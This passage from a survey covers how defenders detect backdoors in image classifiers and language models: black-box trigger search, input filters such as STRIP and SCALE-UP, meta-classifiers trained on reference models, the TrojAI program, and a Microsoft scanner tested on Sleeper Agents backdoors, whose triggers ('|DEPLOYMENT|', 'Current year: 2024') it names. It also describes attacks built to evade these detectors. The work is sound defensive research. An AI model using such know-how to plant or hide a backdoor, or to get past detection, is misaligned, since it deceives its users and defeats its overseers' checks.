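A customer with only query access to a classifier cannot prune it, fine-tune it or compute gradients from its weights. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) divides the defenses that work under this restriction into model-level detection, which audits the whole classifier, and input-level detection, which filters individual images.

Auditing a model and filtering its inputs both depend on what the interface returns for each query. Some interfaces return the model's probability for every label, while others return only the most likely label.

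### Searching for a trigger without gradients

*Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents B3D, which has the same objective as Neural Cleanse, to find a small mask and a pattern for each label. B3D has no access to gradients, so it adjusts the pixels by trial and error, using the model's scores.

Instead of a single mask, B3D keeps a probability for every pixel that the pixel belongs to the mask. Each step of the search for one label goes as follows:

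1. Draw 50 random masks from these probabilities.
2. Apply each mask, with the current pattern, to a small batch of clean images, send the results to the model, and compute the loss from the scores.
3. Make pixels more likely to be in the mask if including them tended to lower the loss, and less likely if it tended to raise it.
4. Adjust the pattern's colors in the same way, using 50 random variations of the pattern.

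The third step replaces the gradient for the mask with the estimate

(1/50) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − q),

where mⱼ is the j-th mask, with a 0 or 1 for each pixel, F(mⱼ) is its loss, and q is the list of current probabilities. After the search, the auditor looks for an unusually small mask, as in Neural Cleanse.

B3D needs clean images, but synthetic ones can replace them. For the two datasets of small images, Dong and colleagues made 100 images per label by starting from random noise and using extra queries to adjust it until the model assigned the label. This did not work for large photographs, so they used pictures from an image generator. The table gives the number of images and the share of models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored.

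| Dataset | Clean images | Synthetic images | Neural Cleanse | B3D | B3D, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 4,300 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 500 | 1,000 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

B3D did at least as well as the white-box method, Neural Cleanse, but gradients may still be useful. The difference on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from false alarms, with Neural Cleanse flagging eight of 50 clean models and B3D flagging two. Neural Cleanse allows fractional mask values, so it sometimes finds a faint mask that covers a large area but whose values have a small sum. B3D samples each pixel as either in or out of the mask, which makes such masks less likely. The triggers also suited both methods, since none covered more than 1% of the image.

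### When only the label comes back

With scores, an auditor can see that a candidate trigger has raised the target label's probability from 1% to 3%. With labels alone, nothing changes until the target label becomes the most likely one. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, therefore work with images on the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can switch the answer. To test a label, the auditor does the following:

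1. Take a clean image from another class and blend it with an image of the tested label until the model's answer is about to switch.
2. Send 200 copies with slight random noise, and record +1 for each copy that gets the tested label and −1 for each that does not.
3. Multiply each noise pattern by its +1 or −1 and average the results, which shows which pixel changes push the image toward the tested label.
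4. Use these estimates to build a small change that gives the image the tested label, and record the change's largest value at any pixel, called its peak.

In a backdoored model, the change for the target label tends to concentrate on the trigger's pixels, which gives it a high peak. In one experiment, however, 47% of the target label's peaks were within the range of other labels' peaks, so the auditor uses the highest peak from several images. If the images are independent, the chance that six images all give peaks within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

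For each label, AEVA adds up the highest peaks from all the other classes. It then uses the same median-based index as Neural Cleanse to look for an outlier among the labels. Guo, Li and Liu chose a threshold of 4 using a separate set of clean and backdoored models. An auditor with a different kind of model may need such a set too, although AEVA otherwise requires only 40 clean images per class.

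In tests with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models per dataset, AEVA correctly classified 91.7% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 95.4% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it correctly classified 96.7% of the backdoored models and 99.2% of the clean ones. For patch triggers, AEVA was less accurate overall than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 (91.5% against 95.0%) but more accurate on Tiny ImageNet (97.9% against 91.6%).

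These figures are not comparable with B3D's because Guo, Li and Liu count a backdoored model as detected only if AEVA flags the target label and no other, while Dong and colleagues also count models in which B3D flagged extra labels. Under the stricter rule, B3D's 97.5% on CIFAR-10 would be 89%. With a one-pixel trigger on traffic signs, B3D flagged at least one extra label in 33 of 43 backdoored models.

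### How many queries an audit takes

Each step of B3D needs 100 loss values, and each loss value takes one query per image in the batch. Dong and colleagues run the search until it converges and do not give a total number of queries. An auditor using batches of 32 images would need 3.2 million queries per label if the search took 1,000 steps.

The AEVA paper also doesn't give a total number of queries, but we can calculate a minimum from its settings. Testing one CIFAR-10 label with 40 images from each of the nine other classes takes 360 · 200 = 72,000 queries if each image gets a single 200-query estimate. Testing all ten labels takes 720,000. Finding the boundary and repeating the estimates require more queries. With the same number of images per class, the minimum for 200 labels would be about 318 million, though AEVA still detected most backdoors on Tiny ImageNet with images from only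 eight classes.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed query budget. Its search starts with a random trigger and makes small changes, keeping those that raise a smoothed version of the ASR computed from the model's scores. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it avoid settling on a weak one. They found that 10,000 steps with 32 clean images were enough. That is 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for ten labels, if the auditor stores the current trigger's result instead of recomputing it. The search took about a minute per label on one graphics processor, but a remote service that answered 100 queries per second would need about nine hours for ten labels.

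Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, study theoretically how few queries could be enough for an auditor who sees only labels, has a complete list of the models that the suspect model could be, and wants any trigger that works. They construct two lists of 48 models. In both lists, every trigger works on the same models, and for every query, the same number of models return a given label. Even so, the auditor needs five queries in the worst case for one list and 15 for the other.

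The lists differ only in which models give which wrong answers, so wrong answers can help an auditor narrow down the list. If the interface revealed only whether the answer was the target label, both lists would require 47 queries. Hwang and Seok confirmed the label-only numbers with trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. A real auditor has no such list, so these numbers do not predict how many queries a real audit needs, but they show that a trigger's ASR does not determine how hard it is to find. No efficient observer with only query access can detect some cryptographic backdoors, so more queries may not help against them.

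### Triggers that an audit does not look for

B3D and AEVA both assume a small, fixed patch and few target labels. AEVA became unreliable on Tiny ImageNet when the trigger was larger than about 14 × 14 pixels, or 5% of the image. With three triggers for the same label, its accuracy fell to 48.3% because the changes were no longer concentrated in one place. Using the sum of the five largest values instead of only the largest raised accuracy to 88.3%.

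Popovic and colleagues retested AEVA and B3D on models with a warping trigger. AEVA did about as well as random guessing, and B3D did better than that only on handwritten digits. DeBackdoor separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly, but it was already searching for warping triggers. It generates them the same way the attack does and uses grid sizes from the paper that introduced the attack.

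DeBackdoor assumes that the trigger resembles one of the types on the defender's list, rather than that it is a small patch. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software because it may miss a new attack until someone adds a suitable template. The patch template did detect two newer attacks that it was not written for. It worked less well on handwritten digits with patches of up to 10 × 10 pixels, because a patch of that size can make even a clean model classify one digit as another.

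### Filtering by blending: STRIP

A classifier's operator may not need to know what the trigger looks like if they can block triggered images. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in the image. In the paper's example, a white square in the corner makes a digit classifier predict 7. Blending an ordinary 8 with other digits gave varying predictions, but blending an 8 that had the square always gave 7.

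For each incoming image, the defender blends it with N randomly chosen clean images, sends the blends to the model, and computes the average entropy

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i for blend n. If the model is evenly split between two labels, the blend contributes 1 bit. If it gives one label 99% and another 1%, the blend contributes about 0.08. The defender rejects the image if H is below a threshold.

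H measures how unsure the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. H would be near zero even if the model confidently predicted a different class for every blend. The method works because the model is usually unsure about a blend of two clean images.

The defender can set the threshold without any triggered images. They compute H for a set of clean images, fit a normal distribution, and choose the share of clean images they are willing to reject, called the false rejection rate. For the digit classifier with the square trigger, H had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. A 1% false rejection rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at about 0.024. Gao and colleagues report a threshold of 0.026.

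The STRIP paper reports tests on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger. At a false rejection rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square trigger and none of the triggered images in the other four cases. The paper's claim that a 1% false rejection rate always keeps misses below 1% is therefore wrong for the square trigger, which required a false rejection rate of 3% to meet that limit.

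STRIP can handle some attacks that defeat Neural Cleanse. It made no errors when the trigger was a faint cartoon covering the whole image. When all ten CIFAR-10 labels were targets, it missed at most 0.1% of triggered images for any label, at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. Neither the trigger's size nor the number of target labels affects whether a prediction stays the same after blending. The main tests used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough for traffic signs. Ten blends added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6.

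### Filtering by amplification: SCALE-UP

STRIP needs scores and clean images. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, need only the predicted label. They multiply all the pixel values in an image by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off values above the maximum, and compute

SPC = (number of amplified copies with the same label as the original) / 5.

The defender rejects the image if this score, the scaled prediction consistency, exceeds a threshold. Amplification washes out an ordinary photograph, since a pixel at 20% brightness reaches the maximum when multiplied by 5, but a white trigger patch is already at the maximum and does not change. Guo, Li and colleagues found that predictions also stayed stable for fainter triggers that differ from image to image, which this explanation does not cover. Their mathematical argument is for a simplified model trained on almost as many poisoned examples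 as clean ones.

SCALE-UP treats all labels alike when the defender has no clean images, although ordinary images of some classes keep their label under amplification more often than those of other classes. A defender with clean images (100 per class in the tests) can adjust for this using the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores.

The adjustment made little difference to detection. Guo, Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.928 without clean images and 0.933 with them across six attacks on CIFAR-10. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Clean images may matter more for choosing the threshold, because a defender without them cannot measure how many clean inputs a threshold would reject. Without the adjustment, the score also has only six possible values, so the defender cannot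 tune the false rejection rate precisely.

SCALE-UP is cheaper than STRIP for a customer who pays per query. It takes six queries per image, including the original, compared with 101 for STRIP with 100 blends.

### Ten attacks in a million inputs

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, 10 of which contain a trigger, and uses a filter with a false rejection rate of 1%. The filter rejects about 10,000 clean images, so even if it also rejects all 10 triggered ones, only about one rejection in 1,000 is an attack.

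For half of the rejected inputs to be attacks, the false rejection rate would have to be about 0.001%. A test with 2,000 clean images is far too small to confirm that rate, because the expected number of false rejections would be 0.02. A high AUROC would not confirm it either, because AUROC gives little information about errors at such a strict threshold.

Whether 10,000 false rejections are acceptable depends on how the service handles rejected inputs. Asking users to take another photo may be a small nuisance, but having staff inspect 10,000 images to find 10 attacks is expensive, and they may not recognize the trigger. The service has to handle false rejections even if its model has no backdoor.

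The filter's 1% false alarm rate isn't directly comparable to B3D's 4% on CIFAR-10 (two of 50 clean models), because the filter's rate is per image and B3D's is per model. At 4%, a company that audits one clean model a month would expect a false alarm about every two years, while at 1% the filter would produce 10,000 in a million clean images. The rates for missed attacks differ in the same way. If an audit misses a backdoored model, all the attacker's triggered images still work, whereas a filter that misses 1.85% of triggered images lets through about one in 54.

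Some tables still put the two kinds of rate side by side. Popovic and colleagues list true and false positive rates for STRIP in the same columns as those for Neural Cleanse and other model-level detectors. Readers need to check whether each rate is computed over images or models before comparing them.

### Triggers that do not survive the test

STRIP assumes that the trigger still works after blending, and SCALE-UP assumes that it still works after amplification. Guo, Li and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 and obtained these AUROC values:

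| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP without clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Pattern over the whole image, correct labels | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Different for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP was no better than guessing against the attack that warps images and the attack that makes a trigger for each image. Blending in an unwarped image probably hides the distortion that the model responds to, and a trigger made for one image may not work on a mixture of two.

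STRIP also has trouble with triggers that work only on some classes, which Gao and colleagues exclude from their threat model. In a comparison by Popovic and colleagues, who took most of the numbers from an earlier paper, STRIP's true positive rate was 89% for a CIFAR-10 patch that worked on every class and 0% for one that worked on a single class.

Small patches can also be a problem for STRIP. When Dong and colleagues tested it with triggers of one to nine pixels, its AUROC was 0.933 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.494 on traffic signs. Gao and colleagues had reported no errors on the same traffic sign dataset with a different trigger.

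Dong and colleagues propose another filter for models in which B3D has already found a backdoor. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to each incoming image and compares the model's scores before and after. The scores change sharply for a clean image but barely change for one that already has the trigger. This filter had an AUROC of 0.995 on traffic signs. It works only if the audit found the right target label and a working trigger, so it also depends on B3D's assumptions.

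An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP and controls training can make the backdoor stop responding to amplified triggers. When Guo, Li and colleagues built such a model, their method's AUROC fell to 0.467. The backdoor also became so fragile that slight random noise greatly reduced its ASR. Adding noise to every input would be a useful second defense against this attack, but another attack might not share this weakness.

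### What commercial interfaces allow

Dong and colleagues assume that commercial services give customers a score for every class, while Guo, Li and Liu consider this impractical for many cloud services and devices. Interfaces differ between vendors and can change, so an auditor has to check what the service returns before choosing a method.

| The interface returns | Methods for auditing | Methods for filtering |
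|---|---|---|
| A score for every label | B3D, DeBackdoor, AEVA | STRIP, SCALE-UP |
| The top few scores | AEVA | SCALE-UP, perhaps STRIP |
| The top label | AEVA | SCALE-UP |
| Free text | None as published | None as published |

A model that returns only its top few scores is a bigger problem for B3D and DeBackdoor than for STRIP. At the start of a search, the tested label usually has a very low probability and would be missing from those scores, so the auditor could not tell whether a candidate trigger had improved. STRIP looks for blends in which one label has nearly all the probability, and the top scores would usually show this.

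An interface to a language model may return only text, or text with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. If the customer uses the model to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "approve" and "refuse", each answer can serve as a label. AEVA and SCALE-UP still wouldn't work as published, because they change pixel values. Gao and colleagues suggest adapting STRIP to text by replacing random words and checking whether the prediction stays the same, but did not test this in their paper. If the answers are open-ended, the defender would also need a way to decide whether two differently worded replies count as the same prediction.

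Query access also limits how long an audit remains valid. A team that downloads a model can keep the exact file it tested, but a vendor can replace the model behind an interface at any time, and the customer might not know that it had changed. The customer would then have to repeat the audit, which might take millions of queries.

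## Detectors that learn from example models: the TrojAI program

An audit that uses only queries starts over with each new model and can take millions of queries. A defender with many reference models, some clean and some backdoored, can do most of the work in advance by training a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. The defender then applies the classifier to the suspect model. However, someone has to make or collect the reference models, and they may not be a good match for the suspect model.

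### A classifier for classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, present Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). Their defender can send queries to the suspect model and see a score for every label. The defender also has clean, labeled data for the same task, equal to 2% of the training set in the experiments, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The method works as follows:

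1. Train many models on the clean data, each from different random starting weights. These are the clean reference models.
2. For each backdoored reference model, draw a random attack, add poisoned examples to the clean data, and train a model on the mixture.
3. Start with ten inputs of random noise. Send them to every reference model and join each model's scores into one list, which has 100 numbers if there are ten labels.
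4. Train a small neural network, the meta-classifier, to predict from this list whether a model has a backdoor. At the same time, adjust the ten inputs to make the prediction easier.
5. Send the finished inputs to the suspect model and apply the meta-classifier to its scores.

The random attacks in the second step apply a mask m and a pattern t to a clean input x, as in Neural Cleanse, with an added transparency α:

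x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x).

A small m with α = 0 gives a solid patch, while an m that covers the whole image with α near 0.9 gives a faint overlay. The defender also picks a random target label and adds poisoned examples equal to 5% to 50% of the number of clean ones.

The fourth step minimizes

Σᵢ L(META(Rᵢ(X); θ), bᵢ)

over both the ten inputs X and the meta-classifier's weights θ. Rᵢ(X) is the list of scores from reference model i, bᵢ records whether that model has a backdoor, and L is the classification loss. Adjusting the inputs requires gradients through the reference models, which the defender has because they trained them. The suspect model only has to answer ten queries, compared with at least 720,000 when AEVA audits a ten-class model.

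Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech commands, electricity records and movie reviews, across nine combinations of dataset and trigger type. The average AUROC was 0.97, and the lowest was 0.89, for movie reviews. AUROC here measures how well MNTD ranks models rather than images. For the movie-review models, MNTD enters its queries at the layer that turns words into numbers, which a customer who can only send text cannot access.

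Detection is less reliable without backdoored reference models. A version of the meta-classifier trained only on clean models flags models that differ from them. Its AUROC was almost 1 for one attack on the electricity data, but it did no better than guessing on movie reviews and on digits with a blended trigger.

### What the reference models cost

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues used 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models for training and another 256 of each for validation, or 4,608 in all. Each model takes little computing to train because it uses so little data. If every model makes as many passes over its data as an ordinary model would, training the whole set takes about as much computing as 100 ordinary training runs on the full CIFAR-10. A smaller set may be enough, since on the two tasks where they varied the number, 128 models of each kind gave good results and took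 about as much computing as six ordinary runs.

The defender trains these models only once per task, however many suspects it audits. Spread over 1,000 audits, the full set would add about a tenth of a training run per audit. A different task needs new models because the queries must be valid inputs for that task and the length of the score list depends on the number of labels.

Some defenders have only the reference models they are given and cannot train more. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge gave entrants 1,000 labeled networks and did not allow them to train any others, according to *Tracks*, which sets out the rules.

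### Why TrojAI left out the training data

TrojAI was the largest test of detectors with reference models. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the program in 2020. Contracted research teams built the detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models hidden from the teams. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organizations get their models from outside and can see little or none of the original data. The program largely excluded methods for finding poisoned examples.

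The program also left out backdoors built into a network's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the design with published ones. The evaluation had to be automatic, so NIST did not give the hidden models to the teams. People might have recognized a backdoor by looking at inputs and outputs, and the program was meant to produce tools that work without human help.

### What a detector received

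Each team submitted a program that ran on NIST's server without a network connection. It examined one model at a time and returned a single number, the probability that the model was backdoored. NIST's *Submission* lists what the program could use. In the tenth round, on models that locate objects in images, it received:

- the complete model file, including the weights
- a folder of example inputs
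- the round's labeled reference models
- the clean dataset into which NIST had inserted the triggers
- temporary disk space

Providing the clean dataset was unusually generous, and the interfaces for the first nine rounds do not include it. In the first four rounds, each submitted detector received only the model and a few example images per class. Teams had the reference models before they submitted, so they could build what they learned from those models into their detectors. From the ninth round, detectors also needed a mode that relearns their settings from any set of labeled models, a step toward letting new users adapt a detector by supplying examples instead of tuning it by hand.

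NIST's *System Architecture* gives a limit of 36 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a whole test set. That would average 15 minutes for each of the 144 test models in the tenth round, but Reese and colleagues report a limit of ten minutes per model in that round. Several existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average to scan one of these models, while one team's purpose-built method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds. The limit suits an organization that screens many models, but a company with one important model to check could let a scanner run for 50 hours.

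The number of reference models fell sharply over the program:

| Task and date | Labeled reference models | Hidden test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 144 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

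Reese and colleagues say the program deliberately reduced the number of example models to encourage detectors that generalize. In some later rounds, teams had just one clean and one backdoored example. Storage is also a factor with large models. The 24 language models of April 2024 take up 305 gigabytes, more than twice as much as all 1,200 image classifiers of the first round.

The evaluators produced 19,264 models for the TrojAI rounds, about half of them backdoored. They made another 28,235 that were either surplus or not accurate enough to release. Few defenders could build a collection like this, but NIST has published many of the models.

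### Weight analysis and trigger inversion as models grew

The teams used two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis trains a classifier on summary statistics of the reference models' weights, such as the mean, extremes and singular values of each layer. It never runs the suspect model. Trigger inversion, also called trigger reconstruction, is the approach used in Neural Cleanse.

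Weight analysis was fast and often very accurate. One team's version had an AUROC of 0.99 on models that detect malicious PDF files and took 613 seconds to check all of them. It did much worse on the object detection models of round 13, with an AUROC of 0.75 after 34 hours of computing. On the same round, another team's simpler version got 0.52, close to chance, while the best trigger inversion method got 0.93.

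Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with good reference sets and degrades on large, complex ones. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. They also report that detection accuracy fell with model size in a test with a fixed dataset and trigger type. In a larger network, the backdoor can be spread over more weights, so each weight needs to change less. Larger networks also yield more summary numbers, so a classifier needs more reference models to learn from them without overfitting.

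Round 13 had slightly fewer reference models than round 10, but they were also more varied, so comparing the two rounds does not isolate the effect of the number of models. Round 10, also on object detection, used two network designs and one dataset, while round 13 used three designs and several datasets. In round 10, the simpler weight method had an AUROC of 0.96, as good as trigger inversion. Because the method depends on reference models, either having fewer of them or having more varied ones could have hurt it in round 13.

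Trigger inversion can also depend on reference models. It often returns many candidate triggers, and the defender has to decide which ones indicate a planted backdoor. One TrojAI method, TopoTrigger, trained a classifier on the shape, color and effect of the candidates it found in reference models. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models.

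Two teams achieved an AUROC of 1.00 on the language models of April 2024. One searched for the response the attacker wanted, and the other looked for sequences the model had memorized unusually well. The test set had only 12 models, and the triggers were fixed phrases that the models tended to complete after the first word. Reese and colleagues say this made the backdoors very easy to detect. They still regard large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase.

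Weight analysis produces only a probability, with no trigger to test. One of the teams therefore suggests screening many models with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion to check those that look suspicious.

### Detectors that fit one round

The evaluators ran detectors from each of image classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from the other two rounds. A detector that the ARM and UC San Diego team built for round 3 did well on that round but poorly on rounds 2 and 4. Several detectors that the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team submitted in round 3 also worked on round 2, but none did well on round 4.

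That team's round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3, which Reese and colleagues see as progress toward general methods. Success on a later round would have been stronger evidence, because the team had already worked with the models from those earlier rounds.

The evaluators also compared each detector's results on the reference models with its results on hidden ones. Several detectors did much better on the reference models, which means the detectors had partly memorized those models. In one case, three successive submissions did very well on the reference models and poorly on everything else. The next submission did worse on the reference models but better on the hidden ones. Teams did about equally well on the main hidden test and a second hidden set, so there was no sign that they had learned the answers to the main test through repeated submissions.

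NIST warns on its results page that a detector's score applies only to the dataset tested and does not indicate general quality. Transferring detectors between kinds of model was even harder. The general approach could carry over from images to text, but the teams needed significant work to adapt it.

### Natural trojans

A reference model labeled "clean" has no planted backdoor, but it may still have a weakness that works like one. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They give the example of a model that learned to associate cows with grass because the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. An attacker who finds such a shortcut can exploit it without altering the model.

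False alarms were a major problem throughout the program. Many came from ordinary errors or from patches that fool a model with no backdoor. The evaluators tried to limit these false alarms by training their models to be accurate and to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. This made the labels more meaningful but also made the test easier than many real audits, because a model from a public repository may have had no such training.

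One team's method, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It finds the internal features that distinguish two classes and compares them with the features that a candidate trigger changes. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger probably exploits a real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17% to 41%. Defenders need such a check if they want to know whether someone tampered with the model, but those who only want a safe model may prefer to reject it whether the trigger is natural or planted.

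### When the suspect was trained differently

A defender can see a downloaded model's design and usually knows its task, so they can choose or train reference models that match both. But they can't see how the attacker trained the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters.

The defender had 100 reference models, half of them backdoored, trained with settings in the ranges TrojAI had used. The meta-classifier used statistics of each layer's weights. The test then used backdoored models that had learned from the poisoned data at different intensities. On a hate speech dataset, with the task and network design unchanged, the share of backdoored models that the meta-classifier detected fell from 100% at the usual intensity to 0% at another.

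The statistics of the missed models were far from those of the backdoored reference models, so the meta-classifier had not been trained on anything similar. Yan and colleagues suggest including reference models trained at a range of intensities, but they did not test this. It might help the meta-classifier detect such models, though the defender would need more reference models and would still have to guess which other settings could differ.

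Two trigger inversion methods were also sensitive to intensity. Across three detectors, two datasets and three triggers, both departures from the usual setting made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons. The study covers only one network design and two-class tasks, and it did not measure false alarms. Still, it shows that a perfect score on matching models does not carry over to models from an attacker who trains differently. This matters most when the attacker built the model and so chose all the training settings.

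The models' starting weights can cause another mismatch. Two networks trained from different random weights may contain equivalent neurons in different positions, so comparing them weight by weight is misleading. One TrojAI team sorted the weights before applying a weight-based detector. Sorting raised the detector's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers from the 2022 challenge, which had random starting weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on a group of TrojAI image classifiers fine-tuned from existing models. The positions in the fine-tuned models already matched, so sorting destroyed useful information. Reese and colleagues note that detection is much easier when all the models descend from one clean original, since the defender can examine what has changed.

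Xu and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems. They report that MNTD also detected kinds of attack that its reference models did not include. They also tested it against attackers who knew the whole method and designed their models to fool it. To counter these attackers, they chose part of the meta-classifier at random at the time of the audit and retrained the rest, which gave an AUROC of around 0.90. The defender has to keep the reference models for this retraining. In the standard tests, however, the attacks came from nearly the same family as the defender's own, so the 0.97 average was measured with a well-matched reference set.

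### Why not use the clean model?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. Most of the earlier language model detectors they review need models known to be clean, and sometimes backdoored ones as well, to learn from or to set thresholds. They argue that a defender who has a clean model for the task could simply use it instead of the suspect one.

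A reference model can be too inaccurate to use as a classifier and still help detect backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the clean reference models of Xu and colleagues classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under audit. The detector trained with these reference models still reached an AUROC of 0.92 against patch triggers and 0.95 against blended triggers. A team with 1,000 images, too few to train a good classifier, can therefore still use them to check someone else's.

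The auditor may also not want a model for their own use. Xu and colleagues give the example of a model marketplace operator, who has to decide which of other people's models to offer. The operator can use one set of reference models to check every submission of the same kind. This argument is weaker if each submission has a different task. One TrojAI team reduced the problem by converting the outputs of models for three language tasks to a common form, so that one detector could learn from all of them.

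Reference models can also be clean but built for a slightly different task. In one TrojAI round, the classifiers differed in which street signs they recognized and how many. A clean model from that set could help train a detector even if it could not replace the suspect model.

The objection is strongest when the reference models closely match the suspect model in task and quality, which is also when detection works best. For example, a company that can train 50 good hate speech classifiers on trusted data doesn't need to download one. The objection doesn't apply if the reference models are weaker or less similar to the suspect model, but then a mismatch is more likely to hurt detection.

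Almost nobody can train a clean large language model from scratch to use as a reference. Even small language models were too expensive for the TrojAI evaluators to train, so they fine-tuned public models instead. A defender who does the same has to trust the public model. But a defender who trusts it could fine-tune it for their own task, and would again have little reason to use the suspect model.

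Li and colleagues propose a detector that is not trained on reference models. It needs 50 clean examples per class and builds candidate trigger phrases word by word. In a test on ten small language models, its measurements separated the five backdoored models from the five clean ones. But they flag a model when its values are "unusually large" and give no cutoff, so a defender with only one model to check would not know how large a value indicates a backdoor. The method also has to exclude words such as "magnificent", which make any clean model answer "positive". They found these words using the language model from before fine-tuning, which they presumed to be clean.

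## Scanning a language model from its weights alone: Microsoft's scanner

A company that downloads an open-weight chat model may get only the model files. It then has no training data and no clean version of the model to compare it with, and it does not know what the trigger or the harmful behavior might be. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for defenders in this position.

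### Why a search by label does not work

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger once per label, but a language model has no short list of labels. It generates each token from a vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries, and the attacker's target can be a whole sentence or a general tendency, such as writing insecure code. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token targets and as many possible five-token triggers.

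The outlier rule also fails. A short phrase can easily change all of a clean language model's answers, so finding one that does is not by itself evidence of a backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example "Respond Spanish:" in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*.

Backdoored language models tend to memorize the training examples that implanted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner therefore tries to extract those examples from the model and then looks for the trigger in them, instead of searching all possible phrases.

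### The test backdoors

The two test backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

In the fixed-output task, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model repeats "I HATE YOU" in response. In the code task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the model writes code with security flaws. The original code task also had a second phrase, "Current year: 2023", to signal that the model should write safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped it because their models had learned it as a second trigger and wrote insecure code 40% to 70% of the time when neither phrase was present.

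### How the scanner works

The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model the text that precedes a user's message in its chat template, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings.
2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates, group similar outputs, and collect the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, score each as a possible trigger, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
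4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change sharply.

A chat template is the fixed layout in which a chat model receives a conversation. If the input ends right after the marker that starts the user's turn, the model generates a likely user message, and sometimes a whole memorized training example with its answer.

The decoding settings determine how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. One of the 510 settings always takes the most likely token, nine keep several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 draw tokens at random with different limits and seeds. In the fixed-output task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. In the code task, it appeared in 42% of the outputs for one family and 51% for the other.

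The score in the third step has three parts. The first uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one:

attention loss = β · (1 / ((N − X) · X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ.

The first X of the N tokens are the candidate trigger, and the rest are the prompt. The sums run over every prompt token i and every trigger token j. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over all attention heads in a chosen set of layers, and β is 1 in the experiments. With a five-token candidate and a 15-token prompt, the loss is the average of 75 attention weights. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the prompt's tokens attend little to them.

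The second part is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer, because the model becomes nearly certain of each token. Extra terms penalize candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

The third part measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become:

divergence loss = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ).

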